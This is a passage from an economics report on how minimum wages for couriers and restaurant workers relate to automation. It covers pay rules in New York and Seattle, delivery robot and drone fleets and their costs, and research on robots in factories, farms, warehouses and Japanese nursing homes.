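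The apps paid couriers $4.70 more per delivery. Higher customer fees covered $2.06 of that and higher restaurant fees $0.52, and the apps kept $2.11 less. But tips fell by about $2.67 per delivery, so customers paid about 60 cents less in fees and tips combined, and couriers earned only about $2 more per delivery in total.

Before adjusting for inflation, hourly earnings rose 129 percent from the summer of 2023 but 79 percent from early 2022, so the later starting date makes the gain look larger than it should. Some of the fall in waiting time may also come from couriers no longer using a second app. Even so, the gain is large, and total earnings had reached $27.32 an hour by July 2026.

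#### Who could still log in

Apps responded by limiting how many couriers could work at once. At one point Uber Eats had more than 27,000 people on its New York waitlist, according to Chamber of Progress. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported that Uber called the law a "job killer" in 2024 because there were 12,000 fewer couriers. It also reported that some couriers said confusing scheduling rules kept them from reaching the minimum. The number of couriers making trips each week fell to about 59,000 in the summer of 2024 and was back to 70,000 by the end of 2025.

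Many of the 27,000 couriers on the waitlist might have received no orders even if they had been able to log in, so the list doesn't measure lost livelihoods. Before the law, about 31,000 couriers a week logged in without making a single trip, though that figure counts people once for each app. Couriers who used to deliver only on Saturday nights, when there were plenty of orders, have lost more.

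DoorDash accused the city of cherry-picking its data and said higher costs had led to thousands of lost orders, according to BK Reader. The market still grew by 24 percent, but the city has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that deliveries would have grown faster without the law.

#### Tips and later extensions

In the week that enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped offering New York customers a tip option at checkout. Average tips on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week but held steady on apps that kept the option, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. The checkout change therefore explains the drop much better than a sudden change in customers' generosity would.

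Since January 26, 2026, apps have had to offer a tip option before or during checkout. *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026), by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, reports that average tips across the restaurant apps rose from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery. At 2.5 deliveries an hour, the extra $1.11 adds nearly $2.80 to hourly earnings. Chamber of Progress, however, considers the fight over tips somewhat misplaced, because tips had shrunk to 12 percent of earnings.

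On the same day, the city extended the minimum to about 26,000 grocery couriers, and Instacart added a $5.99 fee to each order. New pay rules for all contracted delivery workers are due in 2027. Enforcement has been slower. DoorDash's settlement over late, missing and insufficient pay pays couriers more than $115 million, an average of about $440 each.

### Seattle pays only for the order

Seattle's ordinance took effect on January 13, 2024, and sets a minimum for each order:

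minimum payment = the larger of $5.00 or ($0.44 × minutes + $0.74 × miles)

A 20-minute, 4-mile delivery must pay at least $11.76 before tips. The 2025 amounts were slightly higher. The per-minute rate equals $26.40 an hour, which the city set above its ordinary minimum wage to make up for unpaid waiting, though the required pay doesn't rise if the wait is longer.

An and colleagues used Gridwise records to compare 377 regular couriers who worked in and around Seattle with 908 elsewhere in the state. Relative to the others, the Seattle couriers' pay per delivery rose by $3.56 from $10.37, even after a $1.51 drop in tips, but they made 26 percent fewer deliveries a month. These changes almost exactly offset each other, and monthly earnings showed no increase after the first month.

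The time between orders roughly doubled on Uber Eats and Grubhub, an increase of about five minutes, and couriers drove further to reach the next pickup. Within three months, new couriers were making more than half of Seattle's deliveries. This fits the free-entry explanation well, although the study covers only about six months after the law and a minority of couriers. Occasional couriers didn't lose deliveries and may have earned around 30 percent more, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they gained nothing.

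The companies' choices may also have made the result worse. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart removed tipping at checkout. An and colleagues suggest that the companies may have wanted to turn customers and couriers against the law. If so, some of the damage could fade.

Seattle's own report covers every courier on the five largest apps but has no data from before the law. From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, net pay before tips rose from $15.29 to $16.29 an hour and orders grew by 3.2 percent. Orders had dropped just after the law took effect, so the growth in orders starts from a low point and doesn't contradict the study. The report does cite a pre-law estimate of $3.17 an hour, but the campaign group Working Washington put net pay at $9.58 in 2022. These estimates are too far apart to show how much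 hourly pay rose.

In the city's figures, the number of courier accounts active each week grew by 12.9 percent, four times as fast as orders, so each account made about 9 percent fewer deliveries. This is also a sign of free entry, though part of the change may be due to more couriers using two apps.

DoorDash told GeekWire that its Seattle couriers earned over 20 percent less per hour in 2024 than in 2023, and nearly 25 percent less by late 2025. Those figures come from DoorDash's own records and cover only its app, so they don't show couriers' total earnings. According to KUOW's *Seattle approved higher pay for gig workers*, some council members considered rolling back the city's gig-worker pay law within months, but it was still in force in 2026.

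James Parrott, an economist who supports both laws, argues in the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* that New York did better because its rule gave apps a reason to limit entry, which is probably right. Parrott adds that Seattle's apps could have managed courier numbers voluntarily, but the ordinance gives couriers a right to access the apps, which makes log-in limits like New York's harder to impose. Seattle kept the flexibility that many couriers want, but its couriers seem to have spent more time waiting as a result.

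### Contracting out delivery in California

California guarantees app couriers 120 percent of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on orders. In 2022, their average net earnings were just $5.93 an hour without tips and $13.62 with them, according to *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025). British Columbia introduced a minimum wage for couriers in 2024, and Uber Eats stopped showing couriers there the tip before they accepted an order. Customers could still tip, but a large tip no longer helped attract a courier.

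The gap between a courier's guaranteed pay and an employee's wage gives Californian restaurants a reason to contract out deliveries. The two Pizza Hut operators that decided to dismiss their drivers ahead of the $20 wage planned to use delivery apps instead. If an app charges the restaurant $5.66 per order, the New York average, a driver who cost $17.60 an hour before the raise had to make about 3.1 deliveries an hour to be cheaper than the app. At the new cost of $22 an hour, the driver has to make about 3.9. Restaurants with few orders would therefore be the first to switch, although this calculation leaves out mileage payments to the driver and any delivery fee the restaurant collects.

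Each dismissed driver appears in payroll statistics as a lost job, just as if a robot had taken over the route. But a person still delivers the pizza, and that person now pays for the car and is not paid while waiting for the next order.

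## How far have robots and drones replaced couriers?

Robots and drones have replaced very few couriers so far. The largest American fleet of pavement robots probably makes fewer than one delivery for every thousand orders on DoorDash, and people still load the robots, help them when they get stuck and repair them. Robot deliveries could become cheaper than courier deliveries, but each robot would have to make many more deliveries a day than robots have so far.

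### From the kitchen to the kerb

That fleet belongs to Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021. The company's annual report for 2025 describes how the robots make deliveries. Each robot, a box on four wheels, leaves its depot in the morning and drives to a restaurant when an app sends it an order. It waits outside while the restaurant's tablet alerts the staff, who come out and load the food. It then drives to the address, where the customer meets it at the kerb and unlocks the lid with a phone. At night it returns to the depot for charging and repairs.

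The robots steer themselves most of the time. Remote supervisors watch the fleet by video and help at road crossings or when a robot can't find a way through. Each supervisor can look after several deliveries at once. If a robot breaks down or runs out of battery, a worker goes out to fetch or fix it.

Delivery robots don't carry food upstairs, so customers have to do part of the work themselves, as with takeout. People who can't easily get down to the street lose much of what they are paying for, and Serve lists disability-access claims among its business risks. Inventors are trying to automate the last few metres. *Robot delivery dog dumps hot steaming packages on your doorstep* (Borrás, 2026) describes one attempt, which uses a robot dog.

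A worker usually attaches the bag to the drone, which lowers it to the customer on a line, so the customer needs a garden or some other clear space. DoorDash unveiled its own drone in September 2026 and is starting in California, but can't yet fly it out of sight (Popa, 2026, *DoorDash Air unveils a drone delivery system*). If somebody has to watch one drone for the whole trip, it saves little or no labour.

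Driverless cars can go further. In 2025 DoorDash began sending some orders in the Phoenix area in cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company. Shop staff put the bags in the boot and customers come out to collect them. In China, companies such as Neolix make small driverless vans, which mostly take parcels from a depot to a neighbourhood delivery station. The vans replace the driver on that run, but a courier often still takes the parcels from the station to the door.

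### How many machines, and how many deliveries?

These are totals that some of the main operators have published:

| Operator | Machines or routes | Deliveries so far |
|---|---|---|
| Serve, US | over 2,000 pavement robots (August 2026) | about 800,000 outdoors (March 2026) |
| Starship, Europe and US | 1,200 robots leaving university campuses (June 2026) | over 9 million (October 2025) |
| Manna, Ireland | drones over Dublin and Cork | 300,000 (September 2026) |
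| Meituan, China | 53 drone routes (end of 2024) | over 450,000 (end of 2024) |
| Neolix, China | over 10,000 road vans (late 2025) | – |

The Chinese figures are the oldest, and both have probably grown since.

Serve Robotics' *Investor Presentation 2026* (2026) gives a larger total of 1.8 million deliveries, but over a million of those were inside hospitals, where a robot called Moxi carries medicines and lab samples. New York's couriers deliver as many restaurant orders as the remaining 800,000 or so outdoor deliveries in less than two days. They would take less than three weeks to match the nine million deliveries Starship has made in several countries over more than a decade.

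Fleet size is also a poor guide to how much the robots do. Serve Robotics (2026) reports that 792 of its robots, including those in hospitals, made deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, which is fewer than two in five.

The company doesn't publish deliveries per robot, but you can work out a rough upper limit. An average of 52 robots made deliveries each day in 2024 and 273 in 2025, or about 119,000 robot-days in total. If all 800,000 outdoor deliveries had happened in those two years, each working robot would have averaged just under seven a day. The true figure must be lower, because some of the deliveries happened before 2024 or after 2025.

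Revenue for 2026 suggests much the same. In the second quarter, Serve's fleet brought in about $32 a day per working robot. If all of that came from delivery fees, at an assumed $5 each, each robot would have made about six deliveries a day. But advertising on the robots made up nearly half of food-delivery revenue, so the number at that fee would be lower.

At seven deliveries a day each, Serve's 792 robots would make about two million deliveries a year. DoorDash alone handled about 2.6 billion orders worldwide in 2024, so Serve's share of all app deliveries would be less than 0.1 percent. Drones in China have an even smaller share. Meituan counted 21.9 billion on-demand deliveries in 2023, and at that rate its couriers deliver as many orders in about 11 minutes as its drones had delivered in total by the end of 2024.

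### Programmes that closed or changed course

Amazon stopped field tests of Scout, a pavement robot the size of a cool box, in October 2022. It said customers' feedback showed that parts of the service weren't meeting their needs. FedEx gave up on its robot, Roxo, the same month because it wouldn't produce enough value soon enough. Both programmes ended even though employers were still short of staff.

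Starship is still operating, but it is moving its 1,200 campus robots to cities after serving more than 60 campuses, according to King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Starship Technologies (2026) described this as a shift towards grocery chains and hot food. Part of the reason may be that campuses empty out for several months a year, though their short trips and light traffic seem ideal for robots.

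Serve Robotics' trouble in 2026 came from its main customer, Uber Eats. In March Serve expected revenue of $26 million for the year. Analysts still agreed in July and forecast $77 million for 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). In August Serve cut its 2026 forecast to $9–10 million because Uber Eats was sending it fewer orders than expected. Uber also sold its entire stake in Serve after the companies clashed over how to use the robots (Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn’t Want* (2026)). Serve's chief executive blamed the changed partnership rather than weak demand, according to CFi.CN's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026), and the Uber Eats contract still runs until early 2027.

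Serve Robotics has recovered somewhat. Its daily deliveries for DoorDash and Grubhub more than tripled between the end of June and the end of September, and it raised its forecast to $12 million, according to *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026). But Grubhub only joined in August, and Serve's total revenue fell from $3.2 million in the second quarter to $2.8 million in the third.

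The dispute with Uber suggests that robot companies are vulnerable because the app decides which orders go to robots. An idle robot still costs its owner money, while in most cities the app doesn't pay couriers for time spent waiting. New York's pay rule makes robots more attractive there, and Serve lists New York and Seattle among its possible new markets.

### What does a robot delivery cost?

Serve puts the cost of a courier delivery at $8 to $10 and expects its robots to do the job for less than $1 "at scale". Starship says it is close to £1 a delivery, as Stenlund (2026), in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, reports. Both are companies' claims about their own products, but you can check what would have to be true:

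cost per delivery = (yearly machine cost + remote staff + repairs, losses and depot) ÷ deliveries a year

In its accounts, Serve values about 2,000 robots at $47.2 million before depreciation, or $23,600 each, and assumes they last four years, which works out to $5,900 per robot a year. Its working robots are available for about 12 hours a day. The other inputs are assumptions: the robot works every day of the year, a remote worker costs $25 an hour including payroll charges, and repairs, theft, charging and depot space cost $10,000 per robot a year.

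| Robots per remote worker | 5 deliveries a day | 10 a day | 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68.71 | $34.36 | $17.18 |
| 5 | $20.71 | $10.36 | $5.18 |
| 20 | $11.71 | $5.86 | $2.93 |

New York apps paid couriers $8.28 per delivery in the spring of 2025. To match that, a robot with its own full-time worker would need to make about 41 deliveries a day, more than any of the volumes considered here. If one worker oversaw five robots, each would need about 12 or 13 deliveries a day, and with 20 robots per worker, each would need about seven.

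Getting below $1 a delivery is much harder. Even if remote help were free, the robot would need 44 deliveries a day to cover the machine, repairs and depot. The typical American food delivery is about 2.5 miles. Suppose a robot drives that far to each customer and the same distance to its next pickup, at its top speed of 11 miles an hour, and spends ten minutes on loading and handover. It could then make about 19 deliveries in 12 hours. With half-mile trips it could make about 46, but only if people ordered steadily all day instead of at lunch and dinner. The $1 target therefore depends on very short trips, or on repairs and depots costing far less than assumed.

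Serve's actual spending is much higher than the table's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its cost of revenue and field operations totaled $19.9 million, or about $276 a day for each working robot. At seven deliveries a day, that is $39 per delivery. The figure includes hospital robots, software work and the cost of starting in new cities, so an established service should cost much less. But it excludes research and head-office costs. Third-quarter results imply that cost of revenue fell from $12.0 million to about $10.4 million.

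btw.media's *serve robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that Serve Robotics hasn't published its actual cost per accepted delivery or how long its robots are out of service. Those are the most important figures. Serve reports that it completes 99.9 percent of deliveries, but a delivery counts as completed even if a supervisor had to help the robot three times on the way.

#### The people who look after the robots

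Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, about 186 of them (49 percent) in operations. If the operations staff each worked 40 hours a week, they worked one hour for every six hours that robots were available. At seven deliveries a day per robot, that is about 3.6 deliveries per staff hour, compared with 2.5 for a New York courier. The robots would therefore save less than a third of the labour in each delivery. Some of the staff were probably preparing new areas, and the saving should grow if the robots get busier.

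Unlike most app couriers, Serve's operations staff are employees. A remote supervisor could work from another city or country, but the worker who collects a broken robot has to be nearby. In Miami, Serve has opened a small depot where it stores, charges, dispatches and repairs robots, which should reduce travel between separate sites.

### Weather, permits and neighbours

Weather limits delivery robots less than it used to. Serve's previous robot couldn't work below freezing or in more than light rain, but the company rates the current one for heavy rain and for temperatures from −4 to 113°F. Its battery lasts for 48 miles, so distance now matters mainly because of travel time. A 2.5-mile trip takes 14 minutes at the robot's top speed, and longer on a crowded pavement.

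Most American pavements are open to robots by default, according to Serve, and more than 25 states have passed laws that explicitly allow them. Cities can still limit the number, size or weight of robots. A cap on numbers could be especially damaging to Serve, because it would have to spread the cost of its depot and remote staff over fewer deliveries.

Drones depend more on governments. Manna delivered 300,000 orders by drone and then paused because Ireland had no policy for drone delivery, Popa reports. The service was working and had plenty of orders, so weak demand doesn't explain the pause.

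Residents can also stop a service. Starship suspended deliveries in Sheffield, in northern England, after vandalism and complaints about cameras and jobs, according to Тітаренко, in *Повстання проти машин*. Safety is another concern. On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot crossed on a red light in Tallinn and a city bus hit it. The driver had braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were hurt (The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). Starship blamed the lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals, and rerouted its robots around the junction while it investigated. Couriers can misread a light too, but every robot runs the same software, so the same mistake may happen at many junctions.

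### Have couriers lost orders?

No published study appears to have measured what robots do to couriers' orders or earnings, even in the places with the most robots.

Los Angeles would be a good place to look for an effect on couriers, because Serve has 500 robots there in 40 neighbourhoods. If all of them made seven deliveries a day, they would do the work of about 470 couriers with the hours and pace of those in New York. If only two in five were out on a given day, as in the fleet as a whole, they would do the work of fewer than 200. A loss that small would be hard to see in citywide figures, but couriers who wait outside the same few restaurants might well notice it.

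The effect of robots on hourly pay could also be hard to see, because couriers choose when to log in, and some would probably log in less as orders became scarcer. Robots are best at short trips, which a courier can finish quickly, so couriers could be left with longer rides and more deliveries to upstairs flats.

Delivery companies already have the data to measure how robots affect couriers' work. DoorDash could compare couriers' orders, waiting time and earnings just inside and just outside the area its robots serve, before and after the robots arrive. It would also need to count the couriers who stopped logging in, because an average of those who stayed would leave out the people who lost the most.

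## Does scarce or costly labour lead to automation in other physical work?

Economists have found that higher minimum wages lead manufacturers to buy robots, although few factories change their decision. Nobody seems to have traced a wage rise through to robot purchases in fast food or delivery. Evidence from farms, warehouses and nursing homes helps explain why some employers short of workers adopt machines and others don't.

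### Factories on either side of a state line

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, used customs records to track robot adoption by American manufacturers, counting a firm as an adopter once it began importing industrial robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. They linked the imports to confidential Census Bureau records on about 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. Each firm had one site, so it was clear which state's minimum wage applied.

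States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the most convincing test compares firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms have similar local economies but different wage laws. In that test, a 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with an 8.4 percent rise in robot adoption, and the figure was about 8 percent in the other comparisons. Adjusting for firms' size, age and industry made little difference.

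That is 8 percent of the average adoption rate, not 8 more factories in every hundred. The average is low. In a Census Bureau survey, 9.8 percent of plants had robots in 2018 and 11.1 percent in 2019, as Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, report. The rate in the border study is probably much lower, because the study goes back to 1992, leaves out companies with several plants and misses robots bought through an American dealer. Here is what an 8 percent increase means at different starting points:

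| Share of factories adopting robots | After a 10 percent higher minimum wage | Extra adopters per 1,000 factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.08 percent | 0.8 |
| 5 percent | 5.4 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | 10.8 percent | 8 |

The increase is therefore less than one percentage point, and perhaps less than 0.1. If the effect grows in proportion, a 25 percent rise like California's for fast food would add at most about 20 adopters per 1,000 factories. Econlife (2026), an economics blog, notes that adoption sped up in the later years of the study, so an average over the whole period may understate how manufacturers respond now. The study doesn't measure what happened to the workers.

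Similar results from other countries make the finding more believable. Lichtenberg describes a Turkish study in which medium and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5 percent in 2016. He also describes a German study in which the plants most likely to respond to the country's new minimum wage in 2015 had many manual workers doing routine tasks. Freeman (2020) found that minimum wages raised robot adoption in China between 2001 and 2012, with the largest effects in big firms and in industries with a lot of routine work. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (2021) studies the same question using minimum wages in neighbouring cities, which are less likely to reflect a firm's own local conditions.

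Freeman's study found that one robot replaced about 15 workers on average, yet firms that used robots employed more people. Both can be true because the 15 is an estimate of how many workers it would take to produce what the robot adds. A firm whose robots make its products cheaper or better may sell enough to hire more people, possibly by taking business from competitors without robots.

In the American survey, plants with robots paid less per worker than plants without them, the opposite of what you'd expect if expensive labour always led to automation. This doesn't refute the border study, because the robots may have taken over better-paid jobs such as welding, or made the remaining work easier to learn. But wages alone don't predict which plants have robots. Size is a much better predictor, and plants near a specialist robot installer are more likely to have robots. In a 2023 government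 survey, 55 percent of manufacturers had no robots and saw no need for them, according to ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025). ITIF is a think tank that wants companies to buy more robots.

### Why a kitchen is harder than a factory

A robot is more likely to pay for itself in a factory than in a restaurant because it can work more hours there. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 a year and replaces one worker at a time, at $16.50 an hour including payroll charges. In a factory that runs two eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, it replaces 4,000 hours of work worth $66,000, which is more than the robot costs. In a restaurant that needs the extra worker for four busy hours every day, it replaces 1,460 hours worth about $24,000, which is less than half the robot's cost.

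Factory robots also tend to work inside a fenced area, handling identical parts that arrive in the same position. A fast-food worker handles soft buns and loose fries in a narrow kitchen, and switches tasks every few minutes.

Factories and restaurants also differ in how easily they can raise prices. A furniture factory in a high-wage state competes with factories in low-wage states, so it loses orders if it charges more. It has to find savings, accept less profit or shrink. A burger restaurant competes mainly with nearby restaurants, most of which have to pay the same minimum wage, so it can pass much of the cost on to customers.

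Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda collected crew wages and Big Mac prices from almost all McDonald's restaurants in the United States for 2016 to 2020. Where minimum wages rose, the restaurants passed nearly all of the cost on to customers through higher prices, and they didn't adopt touch-screen ordering any faster than restaurants elsewhere. McDonald's was installing the screens nationwide during those years, so local wages had little chance to affect the timing. The result may therefore apply more to cheap equipment that head office wants everywhere than to a fry robot that each owner could accept or refuse.

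### Software, patents and jobs that machines could do

Employers can also respond to higher wages with software, which border studies of robots don't measure. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* compares establishments in neighbouring counties across state borders, using 13 state minimum wage increases of at least 25 cents an hour. Spending on information technology rose in the states that raised their minimum. That spending can include new laptops as well as scheduling software, so it is weaker evidence of automation than robot imports are.

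Amrita Nain and Yan Wang studied inventions instead, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They counted patent applications containing words such as "automatic" and "robot" in the two years before and after each American minimum wage increase from 1987 to 2017. Larger increases led to more of these applications from firms based in the state, but not to more patents of other kinds. Small manufacturing and information firms accounted for the growth. Many patents never become products, and a device described as "automatic" may not save any labour. But a general boom in innovation would probably have increased other patents too.

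If higher wages do encourage invention, comparisons between states miss part of the effect. Suppose a wage rise in Washington State leads a software firm in Seattle to design a better ordering screen. Restaurants in Idaho can buy it too. A border study would then show no difference between the two states, even though the wage rise had caused automation in both.

Grace Lordan and David Neumark took a less direct approach, using household survey data from 1980 to 2015. They classed jobs as automatable if they consisted largely of routine tasks. A $1 increase in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled workers' jobs by 0.43 percentage points, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *New Study Suggests Minimum Wage Increases Have Small Effect on Blue-Collar Jobs*.

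Mother Jones argues that the effect on unemployment is tiny, but it seems to underestimate it. It multiplies the 0.43 by 30 percent, the approximate share of work that is automatable. That step isn't needed if, as it appears, the 0.43 is already a share of all low-skilled employment. On that reading, about 3,000 of every 10,000 low-skilled workers would have automatable jobs, and a $1 rise would reduce that number by 43, to 2,957. If 12 percent of those 43 became unemployed, as Mother Jones assumes from the paper, that would be about five people, compared with between one and two by Mother Jones's method.

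More seriously, Lordan and Neumark didn't observe any machines. A routine job can disappear without being automated, because higher prices put customers off or because its holder found something better. They found that people in automatable jobs were more likely to become unemployed, but Newsday's *Will higher wages lead more people to be replaced by robots?* argues that low-wage workers may simply change jobs more when minimum wages are high. The largest losses, though, were among older workers in manufacturing, which fits the robot studies.

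### Tomatoes after 1964

The end of the Bracero programme lets researchers study how employers respond to losing workers, rather than to higher wages as in minimum wage studies. The programme brought hundreds of thousands of Mexican men a year to the United States for seasonal farm work. The government ended it in December 1964, partly in the hope that farmers would have to pay American workers more.

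In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had used few or none. They found that farm wages and the employment of Americans on farms grew no faster in the states that lost the most workers.

When the workers left, growers of canning tomatoes bought machines. Engineers and plant breeders in California had spent years developing a harvester and a tougher tomato that ripened all at once, and both were ready by then. In 1964 machines picked a small part of California's canning tomatoes, and by the end of the decade they picked nearly all. Growers of crops such as lettuce and strawberries had no comparable machine, and many planted less.

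So a labour shortage can make employers buy a machine that already works, but if no such machine exists, one can't be developed in time for next year's harvest. The shortage also didn't raise wages as the government wanted, because growers had two other ways to manage with fewer workers. This is probably the clearest case of employers automating instead of raising pay, although they needed a new kind of tomato before they could do it.

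### Amazon did both

Amazon's warehouses have had high staff turnover, rising pay and automation, the combination that forecasters expected in fast food. Annual turnover among hourly staff was about 150 percent before the pandemic, the *New York Times* reported in 2021. The company raised its minimum starting pay to $15 an hour in 2018, and its average starting pay was above $18 by September 2021. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot.

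High turnover was making workers scarce. Amazon could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024, according to a 2021 internal memo that Recode reported on in 2022. A restaurant that loses 24 people a year barely affects the number of possible applicants in a city, but Amazon hires so many people that it can hire and lose a large part of the local workforce, including people who don't want to come back.

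In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on leaked plans from Amazon's robotics team. The team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring about 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, when it expected to sell twice as many products. This would save about 30 cents on each item. A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already used about a thousand robots and needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without them. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring strategy, and said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

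The reply and the plans don't really conflict, because seasonal hiring shows how many people Amazon needs in December, while the plans concern how many more it would have needed in 2033. Because turnover is so high, Amazon could also reduce its workforce quickly without dismissing anyone. But the 600,000 figure is a target from a team whose job is to build robots, so it shouldn't be counted as jobs already lost.

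Scarce labour also seems unlikely to have started Amazon's warehouse automation. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made its first warehouse robots, in 2012, when American unemployment was around 8 percent. The robots carried shelves to workers, who no longer had to walk to them. This made each worker faster and let Amazon fit more goods into a building. Turnover and higher pay probably strengthened the case for later machines, but Amazon's size gave it reason to buy the first ones anyway.

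Amazon can do several things that a restaurant owner can't. It designs its buildings around robots, keeps people out of the areas where the robots drive, and puts goods into standard containers. Its warehouses run most of the day and night. The company makes its own robots, so it can spread the cost of developing one over hundreds of sites. People still do much of the picking of odd-shaped products, a task closer to what a kitchen robot has to do.

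### Serving robots and missing waiters in Asia

Japan has had a shortage of restaurant staff for years, and its chains have bought many more serving robots than American ones have. Skylark, which owns the family restaurant chain Gusto, had about 3,000 of them in some 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. A worker loads plates onto the robot's shelves, the robot drives to the table, and customers usually lift the food off. This automates the walk between the kitchen and the table, but staff still do the cooking and most of the cleaning.

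Many Japanese noodle shops use a simpler machine at the door. Customers enter their own orders, as they do at a kiosk, by buying a ticket that they hand to the cook.

There is little good evidence on how serving robots affect the number of staff. Researchers have instead measured how Japanese restaurants respond to higher wages in general. *Just After Minimum Wage Hikes* (Kanayama, Miyaji and Otani, 2025) used records from Timee, an app on which businesses advertise single shifts. For every 100 low-paid shifts before a minimum wage increase, about 28 disappeared from below the new minimum and 27 appeared just above it, measured as shares of the app's shifts. Restaurants had a net loss of shifts, while shops and light manual work, which are also low-paid, had no significant net loss.

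The losses began as soon as the new minimum wage took effect, and late-night shifts fell most. Robots probably don't explain such a quick change, though some owners might have ordered one in advance. It seems more likely that managers decided a few late shifts were no longer worth paying for. Kanayama and colleagues have no data on equipment, and their data from an app for one-day jobs cover only the most flexible part of a restaurant's staff, so the study can't show whether machines came later.

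In Singapore, many diners order by scanning a code with their phones. Lee and Pereira, researchers at the Institute of Policy Studies there, write that someone still has to watch the incoming orders, correct mistakes, pace the kitchen and calm annoyed customers. They don't count the hours this work takes, but their description matches what American restaurants found with kiosks.

### Robots that helped nursing homes keep staff

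Japanese nursing homes are also short of workers, and they have few of the options a restaurant has. The government sets most of their fees, so they can't simply charge residents more to cover higher wages. They must also employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so they can't cut staff much even if a machine saves time.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied 860 of these homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). The robots included sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, and devices that help lift people. Homes with robots may already have been richer or better managed, so the researchers used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots to estimate the effect of those that homes bought because of the subsidies.

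Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, possibly because they worked fewer night shifts once sensors did some of the checking. The method works only if generous prefectures didn't also help nursing homes in other ways, and the finding on keeping staff comes from managers' reports rather than a separation rate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a robot in a short-staffed workplace is there to replace people. Care workers quit partly because they have to lift adults and walk corridors at night, so a machine that does some of this work may help a home keep them.

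A fry robot could in principle do the same for a restaurant, since the fryer is one of the stations cooks dislike most. But a restaurant owner has no legal staffing ratio to meet and usually gets no subsidy, so the robot has to pay for itself, mostly by cutting paid hours.

### What decided whether the machines came

Scarce or expensive labour led to automation in some of these cases, but only where a working machine was already for sale or the employer was big enough to develop one. Affordable machines seem to be rare. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can now perform about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but cost less than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Its index rates warehouse and driving jobs as highly exposed, but not nursing.

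Low pay makes that cost harder to recover. Economists have usually explained the automation of middle-paid jobs by saying that their routine tasks are technically easy to automate. In LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), Jonas Loebbing explains his and Daron Acemoglu's argument that these tasks may also be the most profitable to automate. Saving an hour of work by a welder paid $30 an hour is worth twice as much as saving an hour of work by a cook paid $15, and the cook's movements may be no easier to copy. If wages at the bottom rise, automating cooking becomes more profitable, but the welder's job may still be automated first.

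Whether physical work is automated depends at least as much on how it is organised as on the wage. Tomato growers changed the crop, and Amazon changed the building and the containers, so that a fairly simple machine could repeat the same task all day. Restaurants have trouble making similar changes on site because each location is small and busy for only a few hours a day. Ordering is the main exception, since screens are cheap and customers enter their own orders.

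Fast-food chains have been able to automate some cooking by moving it to factories. The fries at a large chain usually arrive frozen, after a factory has washed, peeled, cut and partly fried the potatoes. The factory can run its machines around the clock to supply thousands of restaurants. The restaurant crew does only the last few minutes of frying, so the cost of a robot there has to be recovered from the labour it saves in that step.

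## What happens to the workers?

A fast-food owner who needs fewer workers seldom has to dismiss anyone, because workers leave so often. If ordering screens eliminate the equivalent of two jobs at the example restaurant, a tenth of its staff, the owner can make the cut within a month by not replacing the next two people who leave. An employer with turnover of 12 percent a year would need ten months to shrink by the same share.

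### Jobs that disappear between two workers

If an owner goes from 20 positions to 18 by not replacing two workers who leave, nobody on the payroll loses a job. The two people the owner would have hired lose out, and so do others every year afterwards. At 120 percent turnover, the owner has to hire 24 people a year to fill 20 positions, but only about 22 to fill 18. Many of those hires are teenagers looking for a first job, or people who need some income until they find something better. Those who miss out probably never learn that there would have been a vacancy.

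If a restaurant installs ordering screens and doesn't replace two workers who quit, layoff statistics miss the lost jobs. In the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the restaurant would report two quits and no layoffs, as in any other month, and two fewer hires than usual. A teenager who then looks for work all summer might appear in the household survey as an unemployed new entrant, but neither survey would connect the teenager's unemployment to the screens.

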